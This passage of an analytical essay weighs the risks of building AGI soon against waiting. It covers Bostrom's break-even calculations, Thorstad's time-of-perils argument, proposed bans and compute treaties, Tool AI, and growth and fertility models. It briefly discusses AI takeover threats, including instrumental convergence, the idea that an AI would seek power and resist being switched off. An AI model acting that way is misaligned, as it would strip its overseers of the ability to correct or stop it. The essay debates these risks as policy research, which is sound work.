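Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises when the risk is below that level, and it leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes are the same. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

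His clarification removes the 97% figure but doesn't answer the objection. With all three adjustments the break-even risk is still 61%, and a deal that killed 60% of humanity for the benefit of the rest would sound no better. The reader made the same point using one of Bostrom's timing models. If the launch risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date comes when the risk is still 32%.

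The distinction between killing and allowing progress does not fully answer this either. People who launch a system that they believe has a 32% chance of killing everyone are doing more than allowing progress. They do not intend anyone's death, which is a real moral difference from the lottery, but the model provides no way to weigh that difference.

### Children, and the survival of the world

Other readers objected that living people care about more than years of good life. People also want their children to be happy, want the world to go on after them, and want to live in a world they understand.

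Bostrom had already considered concern for relatives and thought it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. In the discussion he added that AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to them. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

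That leaves out living people's wish for humanity to survive, which matters even if only living people count. Suppose they value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining lives without AGI, and that humanity survives unless a launch goes wrong. With a 3% discount rate and life after AGI twice as good, survival adds 18.2 to the value of both going without AGI and a successful launch, bringing them to 36.4 and 83.3. The break-even risk then falls from 72% to 56%. If they value humanity's survival five times as much as their own remaining lives, it falls to 30%.

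The strength of this wish is uncertain. One participant argued that it must be fairly weak, since people have few children and do little about climate change. The participant also cited a survey in which people asked in the plainest terms did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. A critic of the paper replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

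The same critic pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. The build-or-never model would have supported any such gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success, even though nobody would be alive today if an earlier generation had taken one and lost.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories share the votes, and thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He also thinks governments act more on behalf of their present citizens than on behalf of everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it means the paper's break-even risks are not his estimates of how much danger humanity should accept.

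### Whether the cures need superintelligence

The lifespan argument would be much weaker if people now alive could get the same medical benefits without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary research or narrower AI will give them 1,400-year lives. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the break-even risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the break-even risk falls to 49%.

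Bostrom accepts that the prospect of effective anti-ageing treatments would be a reason to delay AGI. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to live another 50 years, so it might make sense to launch AGI then, when it would be much safer. One reader complained that he modelled progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimated the chance of such a breakthrough. His main results therefore omit a possibility he admits could change them considerably.

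Bostrom gave no probability in his reply. He said research on ageing had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He noted that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people while they waited. He agreed that if individuals and civilisation could both be made safe, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

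In a comment under his own post, Barnett explains why he doubts that medical AI would be enough. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects cures for ageing, cancer and Alzheimer's to need similar support across the economy, and thinks only general-purpose AI workers could build it quickly. He therefore expects far less from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and thinks general AI cannot be useful without also being dangerous.

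If he is right, though, the cures would come some time after the launch, because the new industries would take time to build even with AI workers. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, the break-even risk drops from 44% to 21% if the death rate stays at its present level for 20 years after a successful launch and then falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

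## The case for not taking the gamble

Opponents of the bet point out that extinction is final, whereas people in a stagnant civilisation can still restart growth. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. As David Thorstad retells the example in *High Risk, Low Reward*, survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation and probably would. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

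Stagnation is much milder than losing 99% of humanity, so a stagnant world of billions should have an even better chance of recovering. Waiting is therefore the easier mistake to correct, because if AGI would have been safe, humanity loses some years of benefits but can still build it later, whereas building AGI that turns out to be unsafe may leave nobody to correct the mistake.

The asymmetry disappears for an individual, because someone who dies of cancer during the wait cannot try again either. This is why Bostrom's lifespan argument favours speed. The asymmetry matters most to people who care about humanity's future as a whole.

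### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much that future might be worth. The paper begins with an argument for haste. Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support happy lives. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. Computers built around a single star might perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. Each star could therefore support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

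He also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion lives. On either estimate, settling space one second sooner would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

But a delay would lose only part of the future that extinction would destroy. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose the usable future is a billion years long and every year counts equally. Adding one percentage point of extinction risk is then as bad, on average, as losing 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. For someone who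 wants to maximise total well-being, he writes, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The exact number of stars or minds hardly affects this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. Discounting the future at 3% a year, however, shrinks the delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point from 10 million years to about four months. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting for moral purposes, since a happy life is just as happy if it starts later.

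The argument supports a delay of any length, but not giving up on advanced technology. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe too, so a ban that nobody ever lifted would be one of the disasters he wants to avoid.

### How the same author came to favour speed

Haggstrom calls the focus on living people in Bostrom's 2026 paper very uncharacteristic of him, but the last part of *Astronomical Waste* already considers a person-affecting view and reaches much the same conclusion. Bostrom argues there that if nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction is bad mainly because it takes about 40 years of life from each living person. That would be a huge disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else.

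Some people now alive might live long enough to benefit, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. The benefits might be enormous. More money adds little to the happiness of someone who is already rich, but much longer life and greater mental powers might not lose value so quickly. If they don't, those who care only about people now alive have a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly, since these people must survive until it arrives. They must weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of people dying in a catastrophe. Someone who cares about all possible lives should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

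Suppose a 50-year delay would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%. On the impersonal view the delay is clearly worthwhile, because it raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 90% and gives up only 50 years out of perhaps a billion. On the person-affecting view it is a disaster, because with the death rates in Bostrom's 2026 model only about 29% of people alive now would survive the wait. Launching now gives the average living person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years, and the delay reduces that to about 390.

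The two views give opposite answers even though they agree on every fact about AI. Most people probably hold a mixture of the two, and the 2003 paper leaves open what that mixture implies.

### A ban first, superintelligence later

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will eventually build superintelligence, once a worldwide ban has given them time to make it safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment, the problem of giving AI goals compatible with human interests, does not look fundamentally unsolvable. But they think humans are nowhere near solving it and could not reliably tell if they had. They compare AI researchers to alchemists who were sure they could make gold, but whose mistakes did not risk killing everyone.

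Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect AI to solve the problem for us, since an AI clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. The plan they currently find most promising is to enhance human intelligence through biotechnology. People somewhat more capable than Einstein might learn to notice their own errors before an experiment exposed them. Even these researchers might need decades, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares are very unsure that enhancement would work, and present it as one of several approaches worth trying.

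*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, potentially for decades. The main limits concern training, the process that creates an AI model, and measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

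| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 of AI chips in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The treaty's upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could go on using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers build more capable models within the limits.

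The proposal lists major drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the enforcement system could make authoritarian rule easier. Its justification for accepting these drawbacks is that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high. For comparison, it cites nuclear regulators, who already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

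The comparison with a risky reactor is strong against a company that wants to launch a product a year earlier, but weaker against the stagnation argument. A country that rejects a risky reactor can get electricity from something else. If AGI is the only way out of stagnation and humanity has only one chance to build it, refusing a 10% risk of failure means permanently giving up a 90% chance of success. The proposal therefore depends on humanity still being able to build AGI later.

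Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is far above 10%. If the launch risk is 95%, success is worth 10 and stagnation is worth 1, building has an expected value of 0.5, so even permanent stagnation is better. Their case then depends only on their estimate of the risk, not on any asymmetry. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that this estimate depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

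### Building tools instead

The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects the choice between AGI and stagnation. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), he proposes closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence while continuing to develop other AI. He worries about systems that combine high intelligence, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and autonomy (acting without close human direction). A program that plays Go better than any human is highly intelligent but not general. According to the essay's website, nobody should build systems with all three qualities until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

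Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power used for AI, set hard limits on it, and hold developers strictly liable for highly autonomous and general systems. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", systems that remain under human control. He expects Tool AI to be an enormous industry, since even smaller models need a lot of hardware. He also hopes AI will help prove mathematically that a program has certain safety properties, such as always letting a human shut it down.

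Aguirre is trying to raise the value of a world without AGI, which is S in the break-even formula. Good tools would therefore weaken the case for the bet even if AGI is no more dangerous than its developers think.

Tools might not achieve that much, however. Barnett thinks cures need a whole economy of general-purpose AI workers, which directly challenges Aguirre's plan. The boundary may also be hard to enforce. Chatbots are already general and considerably intelligent, so a developer only needs to add autonomy, which customers want because it saves them work. A limit on computing power helps, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

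Aguirre's ban may also be temporary, despite the talk of closed gates. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says the choice not to replace humanity with machines might hold "at least for a while". Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he leaves room for people to build more powerful systems later. They differ mainly in how much AI they would allow in the meantime.

### Häggström's reply to Bostrom and Amodei

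Haggstrom objects to the bet without relying on astronomical numbers. In a 2016 book, he wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking literally an earlier argument by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He now says the same of the 2026 paper, with more urgency. He distrusts both calculations as guides to policy, although the earlier one favours caution and the newer one favours speed.

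Haggstrom calls the paper's restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom answer critics by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if misaligned AI might destroy everything before the second paper appears. Bostrom does say that his analysis implies no particular policy. But he also sums up a possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning getting to AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, and a reader could easily take that as advice.

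Haggstrom also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, let alone a 20% or 95% risk, and would find the question absurd. He offers no survey to support this. But if he is right, a planner who launched anyway, believing that people misunderstand their own interests, would be forcing them into a gamble they don't want.

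The second half of his reply concerns Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes many dangers of AI but still insists on continuing to develop it. Haggstrom praises Amodei for discussing the risks so openly but objects to his treatment of instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power and resist being switched off. Amodei argues that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that if laboratory experience shows this theory to be wrong, Amodei should explain how.

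Amodei's point is a reasonable criticism of anyone who is certain of disaster, but it is a poor reason for confidence. If nobody can predict from theory how a powerful AI will behave, then theory can't show that it will be safe either. Haggstrom is most alarmed by the essay's ending, which says that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute and that "We have no time to lose". He thinks someone with that attitude might launch superintelligence without asking anyone else.

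### What if the danger never ends?

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years depends on humanity having a very long future to lose. In the full version of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have little reason to expect such a future.

As with individual life expectancy, the average length of humanity's future under a constant yearly risk is one divided by that risk: about 500 years at 0.2%, and 100,000 at 0.001%. Thorstad works in centuries. If each century is worth v and the risk per century is r, the expected value of the future is

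v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, which he uses as a typical pessimistic estimate, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose people can reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r, and the future they save, including this century's payoff, is worth v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, so r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, which is half a century's value. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save the world this century, but the future it saves is shorter on average. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century's value.

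If extinction risk stays constant at 20% per century, humanity's future lasts about 450 years on average. In Bostrom's comparison, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is then worth a delay of about four and a half years, instead of 10 million.

Assuming that life will improve adds less to the value of reducing existential risk for pessimists, because they do not expect humanity to reach the best centuries. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

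They can restore the huge stakes by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160, but his table and formula give that figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

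He doubts that the danger will end soon. He argues that greater wisdom is too vague a hope, and that uniting the world's nations would increase governments' concern about existential risk by a factor of about twenty at most. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology creates new dangers. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim one at Earth. Settling Mars would protect people from asteroids, but it would do little to protect them from a hostile superintelligence.

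Thorstad's target is the claim that reducing existential risk matters astronomically more than other good causes, but his reasoning also affects the AGI bet. It weakens the argument that caution protects a future of billions of years. It equally weakens the argument that success with AGI would bring such a future, unless AGI itself makes humanity much safer. If a year of life is equally good with and without AGI, the break-even risk depends only on the yearly extinction risk in each world:

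| Yearly risk without AGI | Yearly risk after a successful launch | Average future without AGI | Average future after success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 500 years | 500 years | 0% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 500 years | 5,000 years | 90% |
| 0.2% | 0.001% | 500 years | 100,000 years | 99.5% |
| 0.002% | 0.001% | 50,000 years | 100,000 years | 50% |

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of Harris's summary of the paper objected that AI is the main reason people expect the danger to fall. Others replied that no one has shown an AI could remove every other threat. The omission is a serious gap for the AGI bet, since the table shows how much depends on whether AI would end the perils. But even if a safe superintelligence would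 protect humanity for ages, that is a reason to build one eventually, and to make sure it is safe first. It favours building one now only if waiting is very dangerous.

Another reply, from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, is that a very advanced civilisation might create enormous value in a short time, even if it did not last. The stakes would then be huge again even without lasting safety. But extinction before civilisation became that advanced would also be a huge loss, so the argument does not settle whether to hurry.

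### Whether a stagnant world could try again

The asymmetry fails if a civilisation that passes up AGI can never build it later. A shrinking population might lose the specialised factories that make advanced chips. People might also keep the ban in place forever, and Bostrom suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. Like a swimmer who sincerely plans to jump into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute, those in charge might postpone the launch each time its date arrived. By the time they were old enough to want the cures, younger people with their own reasons to wait might have replaced them.

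Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several groups could build AGI. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. The draft treaty would create something close to such a body, though it would put an Executive Council in charge to keep the arrangement flexible. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China. The treaty would also keep existing AI in use and chips in monitored facilities, so the world would not have to reinvent the technology. But either country might refuse to let the other resume development.

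Opponents of the bet can reply that a stagnant civilisation would still have its books and universities, and could try again unless the cause of the stagnation lasted as long as civilisation itself.

The chance of a second try does not have to be certain, but how high it must be depends on the launch risk. With success worth 10 and stagnation worth 1, and leaving aside the other costs of delay, waiting is better if the chance of still being able to build AGI later is above these levels:

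| Launch risk now | If waiting removes half the risk | If waiting removes nine-tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 90% |
| 20% | 88% | 80% |
| 50% | 62% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 12% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

If the launch risk is 50% or more, opponents of the bet can be quite unsure that humanity will get another chance and still have a good case for waiting. If it is 10%, they need to be about 90% sure, however good the safety research is. Extinction from another cause would also prevent a second try. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of that over 50 years is 9.5%, which is enough on its own to make a launch at 10% risk slightly better than waiting, even if the wait removed nine-tenths of the launch risk. At 0.01% a year, the chance is only 0.5%, and the same wait would be worthwhile as long as a ban or lost technology was unlikely to make it permanent.

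## Would growth really end without AGI?

How much a world without AGI would lose depends on whether its growth would end. Chad Jones's growth model, which Hanson cites, shows how a shrinking population could end growth.

In most modern theories of growth, living standards rise over the long run because people discover new ideas. Unlike other goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Jones (2021), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, slides for a talk, contrasts a barrel of oil, which only one person can use, with the mRNA vaccine against Covid-19, an invention that everyone can use. One discovery can therefore raise everyone's income, and more people make more discoveries. But ideas seem to get harder to find, so each gain may take more work than the last.

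Growth theorists usually assume that the population is constant or growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones works out what happens if it shrinks. Income per person levels off while the population falls towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet result.

### Two plateaus

Suppose income per person is growing by 2% a year when the population starts to fall by 1% a year. Jones's two simple models treat everyone as a possible source of ideas. A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever can do only as much further work as the original population would do in 100 years (1/0.01). The two models differ in how much growth that work produces.

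In one, a simplified version of a model by Paul Romer and others, a given number of people always raise knowledge by the same percentage each year. The remaining work then produces as much growth as 100 more years at the present rate. If y0 is income at the start, g its initial growth rate and η the rate at which the population falls, income finally settles at

y* = y0 × e^(g/η)

With g = 2% and η = 1%, that is e^2, or 7.4 times the starting level.

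In the other model, ideas get harder to find, and the formula becomes

y* = y0 × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

Here γ is the percentage by which income eventually rises if the population is 1% larger, and λ is below 1 if additional people partly duplicate one another's discoveries. Jones takes γ = 1/3 from studies of research productivity and sets λ at 1. The expression in brackets is then 1 + 0.02/(1/3 × 0.01) = 7, and its cube root is 1.9.

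The same 100 years' worth of work achieves much less in this model because the work needed for each 1% gain in income rises with the cube of income. Once income has doubled, a 1% gain takes eight times as much work as it did at the start.

| Years after the population starts to fall | Income if 2% growth continued | Income if ideas stay equally easy to find | Income if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
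| 50 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 55 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| In the end | No limit | 7.4 | 1.9 |

Incomes are given as multiples of their starting level. Jones used these growth rates in his talk. The published article starts from 1% growth instead, so incomes level off at 2.7 times their starting level in the Romer model and at 1.6 to 1.9 times in the other model.

Even on the lower of the two plateaus, the average person would be nearly twice as rich as today. Anyone who values stagnation at close to zero therefore needs a further reason, such as Thiel's fear of tyranny or a high background risk.

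The slowdown would also be gradual. Income takes 43 years to get halfway to the lower plateau and 126 years to get halfway to the higher one. (The article gives longer times, 85 to 133 years and about 250, but its formulas produce those numbers for a population falling by 0.5% a year, not the 1% it states.)

If ideas get harder to find, that difficulty slows growth more at first than the shrinking population does. After 50 years, income would be 1.6 times its starting level with a constant population, compared with 1.5 times with a shrinking one. A constant population would remove the ceiling on income, but growth would still have slowed to 0.5% a year by then.

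Growth in rich countries has nonetheless been fairly steady, which Jones explains largely by temporary sources of growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* (For Our Posterity), highlights Jones's estimate that such sources supplied about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in the United States since the 1950s. They include rising education levels and a growing share of people doing research, neither of which can continue forever. This supports premise 1 better than the population forecasts do, because growth would slow even if birth rates recovered.

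Both models assume that knowledge never decays. Jones notes that if it decayed at a steady rate, a shrinking population's living standards would fall instead of levelling off. The economist Michael Kremer discussed an example of lost knowledge in Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, but he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

Jones also finds that governments might raise births too late. In the version of his model where families choose how many children to have, they ignore the benefit of their children's ideas to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. If a government corrects this early enough, population and income can both grow without limit. But as knowledge accumulates and people become scarcer, one more person's ideas add less, which weakens the case for more births. In his calibration, once productivity growth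 falls below 0.1% a year, even the best policy ends in an empty planet. With the 1% decline in the example and ideas getting harder to find, growth would take about 130 years to fall that low.

### Does innovation follow total output?

Hanson ties innovation to the size of the world economy, while Jones ties it to the number of people. According to a passage that a commenter quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, innovation's link to output should last because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success.

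Total output can grow even when the population shrinks. If income per person grows by 2% while the population falls by 1%, total output still grows by about 1%. In Jones's Romer model, total output keeps rising for 69 years after the population starts to shrink, or for 13 years if ideas get harder to find. Hanson's switch from growth to decline would then lag the population peak by the same number of years.

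Other commenters on the blog questioned whether total output is the right measure. One argued that people should care about innovation per year of human life, not per calendar year. If half as many people take twice as long to make a discovery, it takes the same number of years of human life. This argument is reasonable for comparing whole histories of humanity, but it doesn't help a patient today who needs a cure within 40 years.

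The economist David Weil (2024) argues in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* that slow or negative growth in total output is not bad in itself if income per person keeps rising. He accepts that fewer people will eventually mean fewer ideas, but expects this to happen only after an extremely long lag, because the number of researchers will keep growing for decades as more countries reach the technological frontier and more people in China and India get a good education. In a projection he cites, world population starts to fall in 2075, but the number of people with a secondary education is still growing when the projection ends in 2100. He adds that it is much easier for a country short of scientists to train more of its people than to raise the birth rate and wait.

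Jones's formulas can be used to estimate how much this untapped talent might raise incomes. If the share of people doing research tripled at once, the remaining work would amount to 300 years' worth instead of 100. The plateau would rise from 7.4 to about 400 times the starting income in the Romer model, but only from 1.9 to 2.7 times if ideas get harder to find. How long more researchers could postpone stagnation therefore depends heavily on how fast research gets harder.

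There is also evidence that a shortage of young workers encourages invention. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) studied seven decades of demographic change and found that lower birth rates went with higher output per working-age adult, by enough to leave total output about the same. Places with fewer births also had more patents for labour-saving technology and faster productivity growth. To find the cause, they compared countries' military and civilian deaths in the Second World War, and found that the effect came from having fewer young people rather than a smaller population.

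These results count against Hanson's claim that a falling population must shrink the economy, but they are weaker evidence about the world's supply of ideas. During those seven decades, a country with few births could adopt inventions from a world whose population was still growing. That source of ideas would disappear if the population fell everywhere. Still, ageing societies have so far invented machines to replace the missing workers, and anyone who predicts that they will stop innovating has to explain why they did.

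### Births and living standards

The decline in population itself looks likely, but its timing is uncertain. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* notes that more than two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is below replacement, the level that keeps a population constant. In a 2024 Harvard talk covered by Deseret News (2024), Fernández-Villaverde put the population peak at about 2055, while the UN puts it in the 2080s.

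The UN's forecasting record gives some reason to prefer an earlier date. Weil points out that its demographers long assumed low birth rates would climb back to replacement. In 1992 they forecast that Japan's fertility would rise from 1.5 children per woman to 1.7 by 2020, but it was 1.36 in 2019. The UN has since dropped the assumption, and its 2022 projections put Japan's fertility at about 1.55 in 2100.

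Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think that global fertility is probably already below replacement. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950 and found that fertility is trending downward in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any of the 219. They find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They expect about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies holding at 1.8. They admit that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could overturn these forecasts.

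Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Wherever that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They also warn that policies to encourage births can raise the birth rate in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lives, because some couples just have children earlier.

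That makes Hanson's remedy of paying parents harder to judge. Using estimates from 22 studies, Weil calculates that raising US fertility from 1.71 children per woman to replacement level would take another $5,300 a year for each child. The total would be about $387 billion a year, roughly half of what the country spent on defence in 2020. A society that believed the only other way to escape stagnation carried a large risk of extinction could surely afford this. But the cost would be higher if the payments mostly lead people to have children earlier rather than have more of them. No country has yet shown that money can return fertility to replacement level.

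Low fertility may do less harm to living standards than its critics fear. Weil compares a population that shrinks by 2% a year indefinitely with one that stays constant. Using South Korean death rates, he finds that consumption per person is 7.5% lower in the shrinking population, or 14.5% lower if old people need more than workers do. The transition is harder than the long-run outcome. Between 2020 and 2050, the number of South Korean workers relative to the needs of the whole population will fall by 27.5%, or by 32.5% if old people need more.

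Those calculations leave out the effect on ideas. Weil (2026) includes it, along with public debt and natural resources, in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* He concludes that continued low fertility would probably lower American living standards slightly, after a long delay. Raising births to replacement would make people poorer for several decades, since they would have to support the additional children before any of them started work.

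His conclusion can be right even if Jones is right about the distant future. The loss to American consumption this century is small, but for someone who cares equally about every later century, the loss is the difference between endless growth and a plateau. The case for rushing to AGI depends on caring about those later centuries, but over that timescale a few years' delay matters very little, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument.

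### How much of research AI would have to do

Jones says one way his result could fail is that AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going with fewer people. That would undermine premise 1 if AI short of AGI could produce those ideas.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model both production and research as collections of tasks that machines take over one after another. If one task is a poor substitute for another, the tasks that machines can't do hold back the whole process. Designing drugs a thousand times faster, for example, doesn't help patients much if clinical trials take as long as before. But automation can still support steady growth for a very long time if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks.

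To estimate that fraction roughly, suppose AI does its part of research so quickly and cheaply that only the human part takes time. If people still do half of the work, each researcher achieves twice as much, and if they do a tenth of it, ten times as much. To make up for a population that shrinks by 1% a year, AI would have to take over about 1% of the remaining human work each year. After 50 years, people would still be doing 61% of the work they do now.

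In Jones's Romer model, this slow automation is enough to keep income growing at 2% indefinitely. If ideas get harder to find, it merely holds research effort constant, and growth fades as it would with a constant population. To keep growth at 2%, research effort would have to rise by 6% a year, three times as fast as income. AI would then have to take over about 7% of the remaining human work each year:

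| Human research work that AI takes over each year | Long-run growth if ideas get harder to find | Years until people do only 3% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fades towards zero | 350 |
| 3% | 0.7% a year | 117 |
| 7% | 2% a year | 50 |

AI that does 97% of all research is close to AGI by definition. So if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Jones assumes, keeping growth at today's pace requires something like AGI within about half a century. Slower growth could continue for a century or more with much weaker AI. Neither model requires AGI in the next few years.

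The calculation may overstate what weaker AI could achieve, because the last tasks people keep could be the slowest ones, such as testing a drug on patients or deciding which problem to study. The calculation also assumes that society can choose to automate 90% of research without building a system that could do the rest, and Aguirre's plan has trouble enforcing that same boundary.

### The deadline and the pace of AI

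Hanson's calculation allows for roughly 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation. AI developers now appear to need far less time than that to build AGI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They used the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a largely software-based set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

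Doublings of the time horizon do not always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Progress since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so this flat stretch can't explain it.

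Judgement is a more serious gap. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is harder to train a model to pick a promising research direction than to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Tasks like this are likely candidates for the bottlenecks Aghion and his co-authors describe.

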